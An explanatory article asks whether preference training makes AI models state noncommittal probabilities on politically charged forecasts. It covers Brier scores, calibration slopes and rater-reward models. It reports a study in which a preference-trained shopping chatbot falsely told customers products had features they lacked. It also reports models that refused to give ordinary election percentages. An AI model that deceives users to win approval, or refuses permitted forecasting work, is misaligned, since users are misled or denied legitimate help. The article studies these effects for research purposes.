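# Does preference training push AI models toward noncommittal probabilities on contested questions?

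## What is a noncommittal probability, and how does it differ from honest uncertainty?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can estimate the probability of a future event, such as a recession, a court ruling or an election result. A noncommittal probability is a safe, middling number that tells the reader little about the event. Sometimes an honest forecaster can offer nothing better because the evidence is thin or evenly balanced, but sometimes a model gives such a number even though the evidence points clearly one way.

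The way companies build models gives people reason to suspect that they drift toward noncommittal probabilities. A base model learns only to predict text. Preference training then adjusts it to produce answers that people, or a model acting as their proxy, rate as better. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers also want their models to be politically neutral. If raters like caution and the midpoint seems neutral, both preference training and the aim of neutrality could push a political forecast toward 50%. *Automated Oracle*, accelxr's survey of AI forecasting systems, conjectures that RLHF is the likely reason some models rarely state probabilities below 10% or above 90%.

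For example, a model might have been asked in early August 2026 whether the Democrats would win a majority in the US House of Representatives on November 3. It could have declined to predict elections at all, said 50% and added that a lot can change in three months, or said 85% and given its reasons.

The last of these answers has a real counterpart. FiftyPlusOne's *Election forecast* (2026), which uses a statistical model, put the Democrats' chance at 85% on August 3. On election day, Stanton's *Who will win the midterms?* (2026) listed the reasons behind a number like that: the president's party usually loses seats at midterms, Republicans held only 218 seats to the Democrats' 214, and Democrats led national polling by 8.9 points. Competent forecasters still disagreed about the exact figure. Political Wire's *Forecasters Favor Democrats to Win House and Senate* (2026) collected three estimates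 for the House on October 3: 75%, 93% and 99%. These estimates vary widely, but none is near 50%.

FiftyPlusOne's August forecast also contains a good example of an honest middling number. The same model gave Democrats an 85% chance of winning the House and a 55% chance of winning the Senate. There is little reason to call the 55% evasive, since the model produced a higher probability when the data supported one.

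The Democrats went on to win at least 258 House seats, according to PBS News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026). A single result can't prove that 85% was the right probability in August, or that 50% was wrong. Most of what follows is about how to judge such probabilities.

### Three kinds of contested question

People call a question "contested" for quite different reasons, and a balanced answer is appropriate to some contested questions and a mistake on others.

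Value questions have no checkable answer. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a voter who photographed her ballot and asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, whom to vote for. Claude at first declined. When she asked for links to progressive groups and for strategic options, it gave her voter guides and a description of each race. No later event will show that the first reply was inaccurate, so a developer can have its chatbot decline such questions without making it less accurate.

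Disputed facts have an answer that is already available. In October 2026, *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will* (Katz, 2026) reported that AI Mode avoided naming the winner of the 2020 presidential election, while Gemini named Joe Biden. Many Americans dispute that result, but their disagreement doesn't make it uncertain. The probability that Biden won is close to 100%, so a middling estimate would be an error.

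The remaining kind of question is a forecast whose outcome will eventually be known. The outcome hasn't been decided yet, so any probability from 0 to 100% might be honest, and 50% might be a careful judgment or a way to avoid making one. A politically charged forecast is one whose likely answer pleases one political side and displeases another.

The same topic can raise all three kinds of question. Whether a country should admit fewer immigrants is a value question, how many it admitted last year is a factual question, and whether next year's figure will be lower is a forecast. Because the three questions use nearly the same vocabulary, a model that has learned to be reticent about the value question could plausibly carry that habit over to the forecast, where it does damage.

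### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster is calibrated when events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. In *ElectIt*, a public forecast of every House and Senate seat in 2026, Ebanks, Katz and King warn that no single election can prove such a model wrong. The test is whether events given a 10%, 20% or 30% chance happen at roughly those rates. They also point out that a model whose favorites all win was underconfident, because candidates given a 70% chance should lose about 30% of the time.

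Calibration alone is easy to achieve. If 40% of the questions in a set end in "yes", a forecaster who answers 40% to every one without reading any is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which events will happen. They lack resolution, which measures how well forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. One of the prompts in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) instructs the model to aim for resolution by assigning higher probabilities to events that occur than to events that don't.

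The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, takes in both qualities. For one yes-or-no question it is

(p − y)²

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster's score is the mean over all questions, and lower is better. Perfect foresight earns 0. Saying 50% every time earns 0.25, whatever happens. In 1973 Allan Murphy showed how to split the score into parts:

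Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Computing the parts starts with grouping the forecasts by the probability stated. Reliability is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the frequency with which its events happened, so a high value is bad, despite the name. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the base rate, which is the frequency of "yes" across all the questions. A high resolution is good. Larger groups count for more in both averages. Uncertainty is the base rate times (1 − base rate), which forecasters cannot change.

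If a forecaster always writes 40% for events that happen 40% of the time, reliability and resolution are both zero, and the Brier score equals the uncertainty, 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. A set of forecasts can therefore be entirely noncommittal without being miscalibrated, so fixing one of these faults may not fix the other.

Always writing 50% is a little worse, because on the same questions it adds a reliability penalty of 0.01, the square of the gap between 50% and 40%. accelxr's claim that a model predicting 50% on everything is perfectly calibrated is true only if half of the events happen, and often they don't. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) found that only 30.7% of political contracts on Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts on future events, ended in "yes". A constant 50% on those contracts would add a reliability penalty of about 0.037.

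Language models' forecasts can be well calibrated and still have low resolution. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions, with no other information and no way to look anything up. On events that resolved after mid-2025, which the paper treats as beyond the models' training data, Claude Opus had a Brier score of 0.193 (a reliability penalty of 0.012, minus resolution of 0.034, plus outcome uncertainty of 0.215). Stating the base rate every time would have scored 0.216. Perfect recalibration would remove only 0.012 from the model's score. Its weakness is low resolution, which is what we should expect from a model that has no news to read and is honest about its ignorance. On events up to the end of 2024, many of which the model could have met in training, its forecasts were more informative but less well calibrated, with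 resolution of 0.048 and a reliability penalty of 0.023.

The other common measure is the log score, or log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. An answer of 50% scores 0.69 with natural logarithms. The log score differs from the Brier score mainly in how heavily it penalizes confident errors. A 99% forecast that turns out wrong scores 0.98 under the Brier score, which cannot exceed 1, and 4.6 under the log score, which has no upper limit.

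Both scores are strictly proper. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define this by the expected penalty: a forecaster who believes that the probability is q does best, on average, by stating q, and any other number costs something. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, observe that such rules encourage forecasters to be careful and honest. For the Brier score the cost of shading has a simple form. If the true probability is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is

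q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term is unavoidable, and the second is the penalty for reporting a probability other than the one the evidence supports. This penalty grows with the square of the gap between the two probabilities, so it is tiny for slight shading but large for heavy shading. These are average results, though, and accelxr notes that a risk-averse forecaster facing only a few questions under the log score may still shade toward 50% to avoid one terrible score.

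### What 60% costs when the evidence supports 85%

Suppose the 85% for the House was exactly what the evidence supported in August, and a model with the same evidence said 60%. The table compares these two answers with a flat 50%.

| Stated probability | Brier score if Democrats win | Brier score if they lose | Expected Brier score | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.0225 | 0.7225 | 0.1275 | 0.42 |
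| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

Saying 60% instead of 85% raises the model's expected Brier score from 0.1275 to 0.19 and its expected log loss from about 0.42 to 0.57. The 85% forecast would improve on a coin flip's expected Brier score by 0.1225, and the 60% forecast loses 0.0625 of that improvement, about half. Marking forecasts only by whether they favor the right side misses this loss, because both favor the Democrats. A reader making plans would notice the difference, since 85% means odds of nearly 6 to 1 and 60% means 3 to 2.

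In the 15% of cases where the favorite loses, shown in the column for a Democratic defeat, the model that said 60% gets half the penalty of the model that said 85%. A person who judges forecasts one at a time and remembers the worst misses could easily come to prefer the 60% forecast. That would be a mistake, because the 85% forecast scores better on average over many such questions.

### The calibration slope

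Compression means stating probabilities closer to 50% than the forecaster's evidence or record supports. In the House example the evidence was known by assumption. In practice researchers mostly have the record, a long list of stated probabilities and outcomes, and they look for compression by fitting a line to it:

logit(true frequency) = a + b · logit(stated probability)

The logit of a probability p is its log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). It is 0 at 50%, 1.73 at 85% and −1.73 at 15%. The calibration slope is b. If a is 0 and b is 1, the stated probabilities are right on average. If b is above 1, the stated probabilities are compressed, meaning their log-odds must be moved further from zero to match the outcomes. If b is below 1, they are too extreme. The intercept a measures bias in one direction, and is positive when events happen more often than forecast across the whole range of probabilities.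 Medical statisticians use a and b to check risk predictions, and *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes estimates with a slope above 1 as "too moderate". Le applies the equation to prediction-market prices and finds that prices for political contracts are compressed.

With a slope of 1.5 and no intercept, events the forecaster puts at 60% happen 65% of the time, those at 70% happen 78% of the time, and those at 80% happen 89% of the time. The model that gives 60% when it should give 85% is much more underconfident. If it were that underconfident on every question, its slope would be about 4.3.

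A stable slope is fairly good news because it means the compression can be corrected. Multiplying each forecast's log-odds by b removes it, a step forecasters call extremizing. If a model gives 60% when its underlying estimate is 85%, the 60% still reflects some of its evidence, and a fitted rule can recover the estimate. But a forecast of 50% has log-odds of zero, which stay at zero whatever the slope, so the correction can't show which side the model would have favored.

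The slope has other limitations. It can't be calculated for a forecaster who gives the same number to every question, because fitting a line requires forecasts that vary. Detecting these uninformative forecasts requires comparing their resolution with that of a forecaster who had the same information. A pooled slope can also hide opposite errors. If a model is too extreme about sports and too timid about politics, its overall slope may still be near 1. Van Calster and colleagues warn that a slope near 1 and an intercept near 0 do not guarantee good calibration, and they advise plotting the whole curve. In *Use and misuse of the calibration slope*, Stevens and Poppe reviewed 33 medical validation papers from 2017 and 2018 and found that 17 used the slope as their only measure of calibration.

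Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases where the event happened and 200 where it did not to plot the curve. The test by Li and colleagues had roughly 1,500 later questions, but only 64 were about politics, too few to meet that minimum.

### Answers that look like compression

A model can sound evasive without compressing its probabilities. Verbal hedging means qualifying or balancing a statement in words, whether or not any number changes. Opper's *who will win the midterms 2026?* put that question to eight models when the newest polls they cited were from late May 2026. The replies were very cautious, and several began by calling a confident prediction impossible or premature, but most then explained why the Democrats had the advantage. Only Claude Opus 4.7 gave a probability for the outcome it thought most likely, putting a Democratic House with a Republican Senate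 at 40–50%. That range is less noncommittal than it looks, because there are four possible combinations of party control, and an even spread would give each of them 25%.

This was one question from one company's website, and it did not ask for a probability, so the lack of numbers in the answers is not evidence about compression. Some of the caution also came from misjudging the date. Grok 4.3 and GLM 5.1 wrote as if the election were about two years away, and Claude Opus 4.7 as if it were more than a year away. A model that makes this mistake can be honestly unsure. The amount of hedging in an answer also may not match its probability, since a model can give 85% with three paragraphs of caveats or 55% with none.

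Refusal is different again, since it leaves no number to score. Recording refusals as 50% would make a model's probabilities look compressed toward the middle when it had given none for those questions. Li and colleagues faced a similar problem with Claude Sonnet 4.6, because they could read a probability from it on only 1,152 of the later questions, against about 1,500 for the other models. They left the failures out of their comparisons, reasoning that such failures are not random and that treating them as 0.5 would bias the result.

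Some models default to "nothing will change" or "probably not". This is also a way of playing safe, but it produces low probabilities rather than middling ones. accelxr cites a 2024 test by Pratt and colleagues in which Google's PaLM 2 scored very well (0.050) on events that did not happen and very badly (0.341) on events that did. The average looked respectable because most events in such question sets don't happen. Asking the opposite question helps distinguish these habits. Asked in August whether Democrats would win the House, and then whether Republicans would keep it, a compressed model gives about 50% both times. A model that defaults to the status quo gives the first a low number and the second a high one. A model that defaults to "no" gives both low numbers, which add up to less than 100%.

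The hardest answer to classify is a 50% that was never meant as a probability. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, examined surveys that asked people for the chances of fairly unlikely events, such as dying of breast cancer, and got more answers of 50 than made sense as estimates. In two studies, they traced the excess to the open-ended format, in which some people wrote 50 to mean "fifty-fifty", an expression of having no idea. The excess disappeared when they offered a scale with the response options printed on it. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is "Fifty‐Fifty"?*, worked on redistributing the excess 50s, on the view that they express a lack of knowledge and not a numerical belief. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked people more directly what they meant. They had 1,020 people judge their chances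 of living or dying over the next ten years and then say whether each number was a good estimate or whether they did not know the chances.

These studies all concern people, but language models learn from human writing, where "fifty-fifty" can mean either an even chance or "no idea." A model may well have learned to write 50% for "no idea" before any preference training. If so, an excess of 50% forecasts could be mistaken for an effect of that training. And if the excess appears with one response format and disappears with another, it is a poor guide to what the forecaster believes.

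### What the hypothesis predicts

If preference training and the demand for neutrality push models toward the middle, calibration slopes should show three patterns. Post-trained models, the versions the public uses, should have slopes above 1. Their slopes should also be larger than they were before preference training, since any compression already present in the base model must have another cause. Finally, the slopes should be larger still on politically charged forecasts than on other questions of similar difficulty. If a model pulls its forecasts about rainfall and football toward 50% as strongly as its forecasts about elections, the compression is general and politics doesn't explain it.

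## How could preference training pull a stated number toward the middle?

Preference training could produce those slopes only if it rewarded cautious numbers more than informative ones. The mathematics doesn't guarantee this. Whether it happens depends on what raters like and how training uses their choices to change the model.

### From rated pairs to a trained model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. Developers first fine-tune a base model to imitate examples of good answers. This model writes pairs of answers to the same prompt, and raters mark the one they prefer in each pair. Developers fit a reward model to those choices, then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers score highly.

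The reward model usually rests on the Bradley-Terry formula, which converts comparisons into scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the reward and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. If two answers have equal rewards, raters should split evenly between them. If the rewards differ by 1, raters should choose the higher-reward answer 73% of the time, and if they differ by 3, 95% of the time. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the raters' recorded choices most likely. Only the differences between rewards matter, since adding the same amount to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged.

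Reinforcement learning then maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the model as it stood after the demonstrations. The penalty keeps the model from wandering into text where the reward model is unreliable, or from collapsing onto one high-scoring answer. A constant, β, sets its strength. The best policy under this objective is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

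where x is the prompt, y is an answer and π_ref(y|x) is the reference model's probability of giving that answer. Training multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Direct preference optimization, the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, aims at the same policy without fitting a separate reward model, so the argument below applies to it too.

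These formulas don't include the outcome of the event. A rater who compares two forecasts in August can't know what will happen in November, so the reward measures approval at the time of the answer. It is therefore highest for the number raters like most, even when that differs from the honest probability, which a proper scoring rule would favor.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a shopping chatbot that had access to the features of several products, while a larger language model played the customer and rated the service. When the customer rated the conversation immediately, satisfaction rose throughout training, but the real value of the purchases fell until it was negative. When the customer saw the simulated result of the purchase before rating, both satisfaction and real value rose.

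In that experiment the chatbot became too optimistic rather than too cautious. It told customers that a product had the 8K resolution they wanted when it didn't. This suggests that when raters judge answers before the outcome is known, a model can drift toward whatever they prefer, so its probabilities would drift toward 50% only if raters preferred answers near 50%.

### Two camps of raters

Political disagreement among raters is a plausible reason why they might prefer probabilities near the middle. Suppose half the raters believe an event has a 20% chance and half believe it has an 80% chance, while the evidence supports 75%. Each rater dislikes a forecast more the further it is from their own belief. The table gives the average disapproval for several stated probabilities under three assumptions. In the last column, raters reward decisiveness by reducing their disapproval by half of the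 forecast's distance from 50%.

| Stated probability | Squared distance | Plain distance | Squared distance, less a bonus for decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| 25% | 0.1525 | 0.30 | 0.0275 |
| 50% | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 75% | 0.1525 | 0.30 | 0.0275 |
| 80% | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.03 |

If disapproval grows with the square of the distance, it is lower for 50% (0.09) than for 75% (0.1525), because 50% moderately offends both camps while 75% pleases one and badly offends the other. If disapproval grows in proportion to distance, every number from 20% to 80% ties, because each step toward one camp is an equal step away from the other. With the bonus for decisiveness, 50% becomes the worst number in the table. The honest answer, 75%, then ties for best with 25%, which is badly wrong, because none of these calculations takes the evidence into account.

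If raters' disapproval grows with the square of a number's distance from their own belief, the number that draws the least disapproval is the average of their beliefs. That average is 50% here only because the camps are the same size and equally far from the middle. If 70% of the raters held the 80% belief and the rest held the 20% belief, it would be 62%. An unbalanced pool of raters could therefore pull forecasts toward the outcome one party hopes for. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* that open-source reward models already leaned left, which gives some reason to expect imbalance.

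Raters may also change their minds as they read. If a well-argued answer moved every rater halfway from their prior belief to 75%, the two camps would move from 20% and 80% to 47.5% and 77.5%, and the best-rated number would rise to 62.5%. The pull toward the middle is therefore strongest when raters ignore the answer's reasoning.

### What a choice between two answers leaves out

The squared-distance example assumes that the training records how much each rater dislikes an answer. Usually it records only which of two answers each rater prefers. If the answers are 50% and 75%, the raters who believe 20% choose 50%, and the raters who believe 80% choose 75%. The vote is even, so the reward gap is zero. The first group dislikes 75% far more than the second dislikes 50%, but the labels don't record that difference.

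Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when raters differ in ways not captured in the reward model's input, the fitted reward ranks answers by Borda count, which scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. With seven possible forecasts (5%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 80% and 95%), the low camp ranks 20% above all six others and the high camp ranks it above only 5%, so 20% wins 7 of 12 contests. The 50% forecast wins three contests in each camp, or 6 of 12, so the camps' own forecasts of 20% and 80% finish slightly ahead of the midpoint.

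The same paper gives a condition under which the fitted reward ranks answers by average approval. Roughly, the raters' disagreements must look like random noise with the same spread for every answer. Two political camps violate this condition because they agree about how bad an answer of 50% is but disagree sharply about 80%.

Some of the pull returns if raters are inconsistent. Suppose each rater chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with a personal reward of minus ten times the squared distance. The low camp then picks 50% over 75% in 89% of comparisons because its preference is strong, while the high camp picks 75% in only 71% because its preference is weaker. Overall, 50% wins 59% of the time, which gives it a reward advantage of about 0.38. So even when both camps strongly dislike distant numbers, the pull toward the middle requires raters to choose more consistently when their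 preferences are stronger.

### How a small preference becomes a different answer

Suppose the reference model writes "75%" half the time and "50%" a tenth of the time. The reward model scores "50%" 1 point higher than "75%", and β is 0.5. Training multiplies the odds of "50%" against "75%" by exp(1/0.5), or about 7.4. The odds rise from 1:5 to about 1.5:1, so "50%" becomes more likely than "75%". If all other numbers get the same reward as "75%", the trained model writes "50%" about 45% of the time and "75%" about 31% of the time.

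The result depends on the reward gap divided by β. With β at 1, the same gap would leave "75%" ahead. With β at 0.1, a gap of only 0.2 would produce the shift just described. A gap of 0.2 means that raters choose "50%" in 55% of comparisons, so a preference too slight for any individual rater to notice can determine the model's most common answer. The 0.38 advantage from the inconsistent raters would leave "75%" ahead at β = 0.5, but at β = 0.1 it would put "50%" ahead by almost 9 to 1.

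In this shift, the model replaces an informative answer, such as 75%, with an uninformative one on some fraction of its attempts, so a user who asks many times and averages the replies would still get a number above 50%. A calibration slope describes a smooth compression instead, in which the model would shade 75% down to 65%.

Actual training also stops short of the ideal policy. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) analyzes how updates during reinforcement learning can amplify answers that the model already favors, and connects this to the loss of variety that researchers often see afterward. In the example, that tendency would initially help "75%", since the model starts out writing it five times as often, and a preference for the midpoint would have to overcome this advantage.

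### Other ways for caution to enter

A model can learn caution from written demonstrations, before raters compare any answers. A person who writes a demonstration about an election may open with a stock disclaimer that nobody can predict elections, and then avoid leaning either way. A model that imitates such answers starts preference training with more of its probability already on "50%". In the example above, at β = 0.5, raters would have to choose "50%" over "75%" in more than 69% of comparisons to make it the more likely answer. If the demonstrations had raised the share of "50%" from 10% to 25% and cut the share of "75%" from 50% to 35%, a preference of just over 54% would be enough. Comparing the base model with the finished one would not separate the effect of the demonstrations from that of preference training, so researchers would also need to test the model between the two stages.

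Developers can also replace human raters with a language model judge that labels pairs according to written principles, as Rafailov and colleagues describe. One principle might be to prefer the answer that favors neither side. That is reasonable for a question about abortion law, but on a forecast the judge could apply it by choosing the number nearest 50%. Because the judge applies the same rule to every pair, its choices would not cancel out as those of opposing human camps partly do. If it chose "50%" in 95% of comparisons, the reward gap would be 2.9, and training at β = 0.5 would multiply the odds of "50%" by about 360.

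It is unclear how an AI judge would apply a principle of neutrality. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), most of the AI judges tested marked answers down for uncertain wording, though the effect was smaller in larger models. To pull a stated number toward the middle, the principle would have to outweigh that penalty or apply to a number given without uncertain wording.

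The remaining possibility is spillover, in which a trained habit of declining or balancing value questions carries over to forecasts. Tomihari's analysis suggests one way this could happen. It divides each training example's effect on other prompts into two components, one of which depends on how similar the model's internal representations of the texts are. In two small models, these representations were quite similar even across different samples, with average cosine similarities of 0.61 and 0.66 on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. When the similarity is positive, rewarding a word in one context makes this component push up that word more than any other in the second context. The other component distinguishes contexts better, and Tomihari argues that effective learning relies on it. Spillover from a balanced answer on gun control to a forecast about a gun-control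 bill is therefore mathematically possible but not guaranteed.

Experiments confirm that preference training on one subject can alter answers on another. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested models that had received preference training on shopping advice. On political prompts, their use of "weasel words", vague qualifiers such as "many experts say", increased by around 9.8%. An AI judge identified these, a task on which human readers agreed poorly with one another. The same training also made the models bolder about products. When the chatbot had no information about a feature, the share of replies claiming that the product had it rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The training didn't make the models more cautious in general, and the political result concerns verbal hedging, so it is hard to predict how the training would affect a stated probability.

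Refusals are a more direct sign that models' reticence can extend to numerical questions. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) asked models for percentages about the candidates in the 2024 US presidential election. Some declined, often saying they couldn't predict the election accurately. Others cited the risk of influencing voters. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, declined for Kamala Harris but answered for Donald Trump, which looks more like a learned reaction to particular wording than a judgment about the evidence. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026) also found refusals when it asked models for numerical predictions about contested values, and suggests safety training as the likely cause. Fine-tuning on the task greatly reduced or eliminated these refusals. But refusals can't show that the models that did answer moved their numbers toward 50%.

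Training for political even-handedness doesn't have to make a model evasive. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) trained a model to treat political requests consistently. Its refusals fell from 4% to 0%. When asked for one side, it volunteered caveats or counterarguments in 43% of answers, up only slightly from 39%. The paper describes how often a model adds these as mostly a matter of the developer's style. If so, the risk of spillover into stated probabilities depends on which habits a developer rewards on value questions, and it is greater if the developer rewards refusals and stock caveats.

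### Rewards for checkable answers

Much of the reinforcement learning in current models uses no raters, because a computer can check the answer to a mathematics problem or a programming task. This procedure doesn't favor the midpoint, but it doesn't train the model to state an honest probability either. If a model gets 1 point for naming the winner of an election and 0 for naming the loser, "the Democrats, 60%" and "the Democrats, 99%" get the same reward. The model does best by always naming the likelier winner, whatever probability it attaches, so the stated probability can drift.

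*SanSi* (2026) fixes this by subtracting the probability of the chosen option from the reward. Its model chooses among options and gives each a probability, so a right answer given 60% earns 0.4 and a wrong answer given 60% loses 0.6. Averaged over the options the model might choose, this reward pushes its probabilities in the direction that lowers the Brier score. For forecasts, developers can use a proper scoring rule as the reward once the events have resolved, as *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) does with five different rules. But training on outcomes can make probabilities too extreme. Without guardrails, the model in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) drifted toward 0 and 1. The two-camp example produces the opposite fault, so a model that goes through both kinds of training could end up with probabilities that are too extreme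 or too close to the middle.

### Has anyone measured how raters score political forecasts?

No published study appears to have had people or a reward model score the probability stated in a politically charged forecast. The two-camp example is therefore still a hypothesis about raters, and the best available evidence comes from related tasks.

The closest political evidence comes from *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), in which 7,434 Americans rated AI answers on 20 divisive issues, such as abortion and gun control. With approval converted to a scale from 0 to 1, answers arguing one side scored about 0.75 with people on that side and just under 0.5 with their opponents. Balanced answers, with a short paragraph for each side, scored 0.69 with the more liberal side and 0.68 with the more conservative side. With equal numbers of raters on each side,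 a balanced answer would average about 0.69 and a one-sided answer about 0.61. Switching from a one-sided answer to a balanced one loses a little approval from the favored side and gains a lot from the other, which is the pattern that squared disapproval produces.

Two features of the study limit what we can learn from it about forecasts. First, participants rated each answer on a scale, which recorded how strongly they felt, while a choice between two answers could have lost that information. On average, each side still rated the answer that agreed with it highest. Second, Stray and colleagues deliberately chose questions about values, such as whether people favor a carbon tax, rather than questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. People who welcome two paragraphs of argument about a policy may not welcome a 50% chance for an event they think is nearly certain. Even on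 value questions, one participant complained that a balanced answer about school vouchers treated a wrong position as legitimate.

*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined human ratings of the written reasons behind forecasts in a geopolitical tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. The ratings had a correlation of only 0.07 with the accuracy of individual forecasts. The average rating had a correlation of 0.62 with the square root of the word count, although longer explanations were no more accurate. The raters judged the explanations and not the probabilities, so this is no evidence that they liked middling numbers. It does suggest that approval is a poor guide to accuracy, even when people are looking at real forecasts. If raters favor answers with long lists of caveats because they look thorough, training could also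 reinforce the cautious numbers attached to those answers, even though the raters did not mean to reward the numbers.

That kind of indirect reward matters because raters may seldom judge numbers by themselves. Leng, Huang and colleagues (*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, 2024) note that the datasets used to train reward models generally lack prompts that ask for a confidence score. A reward model trained on such data has to extrapolate from prose to score an answer of "50%" or "75%". The biases researchers have measured so far run against caution. Leng and colleagues found that reward models favored high stated confidence, and Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (*Relying on the Unreliable*, 2024) found that human raters marked down uncertain wording. However, both results concern confidence in an answer, and a model can say with complete confidence that an event has a 50% chance.

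## Does preference training make models more confident or less?

On questions with known answers, preference training usually makes models more confident, often more than their accuracy justifies. If it had the same effect on forecasts, calibration slopes would fall below 1, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. It is hard to tell whether it does, because researchers use "confidence" for several different quantities.

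Suppose a model answers a trivia question with "Canberra, 90% sure". The 90% is its stated confidence in that answer. The model also has a token probability for "Canberra", which is the internal probability of writing that word next. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) This might be 99%. A forecast, such as an 85% chance that the Democrats win the House, is also a stated probability, but the number is itself the answer. Nearly all the evidence from questions with known answers concerns token probabilities or stated confidence in an answer.

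### Token probabilities

The worry about overconfidence began with token probabilities. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Their preference-trained models looked far too confident, although a simple correction largely fixed this. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plotted GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training. The base model was close to perfectly calibrated, and the post-trained model was clearly less so.

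The correction, temperature scaling, raises every probability to the same power and rescales the results to add up to 1. With two options, this multiplies the log-odds by a constant, so the fitted power is the calibration slope with the intercept fixed at zero. If one constant corrects most of the miscalibration, training has mainly made the probabilities more extreme without changing their order.

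Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) give the usual explanation for the stretching in *Just Ask for Calibration*. A base model learns to match how often each continuation occurs, while reinforcement learning rewards it for concentrating on the preferred one. If 70% of the training text answers A and 30% answers B, a base model that has learned this well writes A 70% of the time. With the reward gap of 1 and β of 0.5 from the previous section's example, preference training would raise that to 95%, though neither figure measures how likely A is to be true.

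Later work found the same effect in newer models. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, asked five base models and their post-trained versions 22,267 factual questions. They counted the wrong answers to which a model gave an average token probability of at least 95%. These confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common after post-training. In Qwen3-8B, a small open model, they rose from 50 to 1,768. Confident correct answers also became more common, but by much less. At that level of confidence, the base version of Qwen3-8B was wrong about 3% of the time and the post-trained version about 26% of the time.

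Part of the increase came from the chat format, which the base models did not use. When Huang and colleagues gave three of the post-trained models the same bare prompts, confident errors were still 4 to 14 times as common as in the base models. All these models are small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and their accuracy fell by 8 to 11 percentage points after post-training, so the increase may be smaller in the best commercial models.

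"Post-training" covers several procedures with different effects. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained one model in three ways on the same data. Supervised fine-tuning, which imitates example answers, left it well calibrated, with an average gap of 0.034 between confidence and accuracy. Reinforcement learning and direct preference optimization both sharpened its confidence. Calibration error also fell with both methods, but mainly because the model became more accurate. The version trained by direct preference optimization was worse at giving its right answers more confidence than its wrong ones. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the result suggests that later supervised training can undo some of the harm to calibration.

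### Stated confidence in an answer

A model with overconfident token probabilities can still state a reasonable confidence when asked. Tian and colleagues compared stated confidence with estimated internal probabilities in five post-trained chat models, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and two versions of Claude. To estimate a model's internal probability, they asked each question ten times and measured the share of replies that gave the most common answer. On trivia questions, the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers, was 0.140 for ChatGPT's estimated internal probabilities and 0.068 for its stated confidence. For GPT-4, the figures were 0.078 and 0.024.

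The advantage did not always hold. Claude 1's stated confidence was worse than its internal probabilities on science questions, and every model did badly on questions built around common misconceptions. Asking a model for several possible answers before its confidence level often helped. For ChatGPT on science questions, this cut the error in its stated confidence from 0.234 with one guess to 0.065 with four.

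These results contradicted the idea that preference training had destroyed the models' ability to express uncertainty. But Tian and colleagues did not measure stated confidence before preference training, so they could not tell whether the training had improved or worsened it. A low calibration error also doesn't show that a model's stated probabilities are informative, since a model that always states 50% can have a low error if half its answers are correct.

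Leng and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuned versions of two open models, Llama3-8B and Tulu-2-7B, with versions that had also undergone preference training. One model was preference-trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method, and the other with direct preference optimization. Each version answered commonsense multiple-choice questions and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The supervised versions spread their ratings over much of the scale, while the preference-trained ones gave mostly high ratings.

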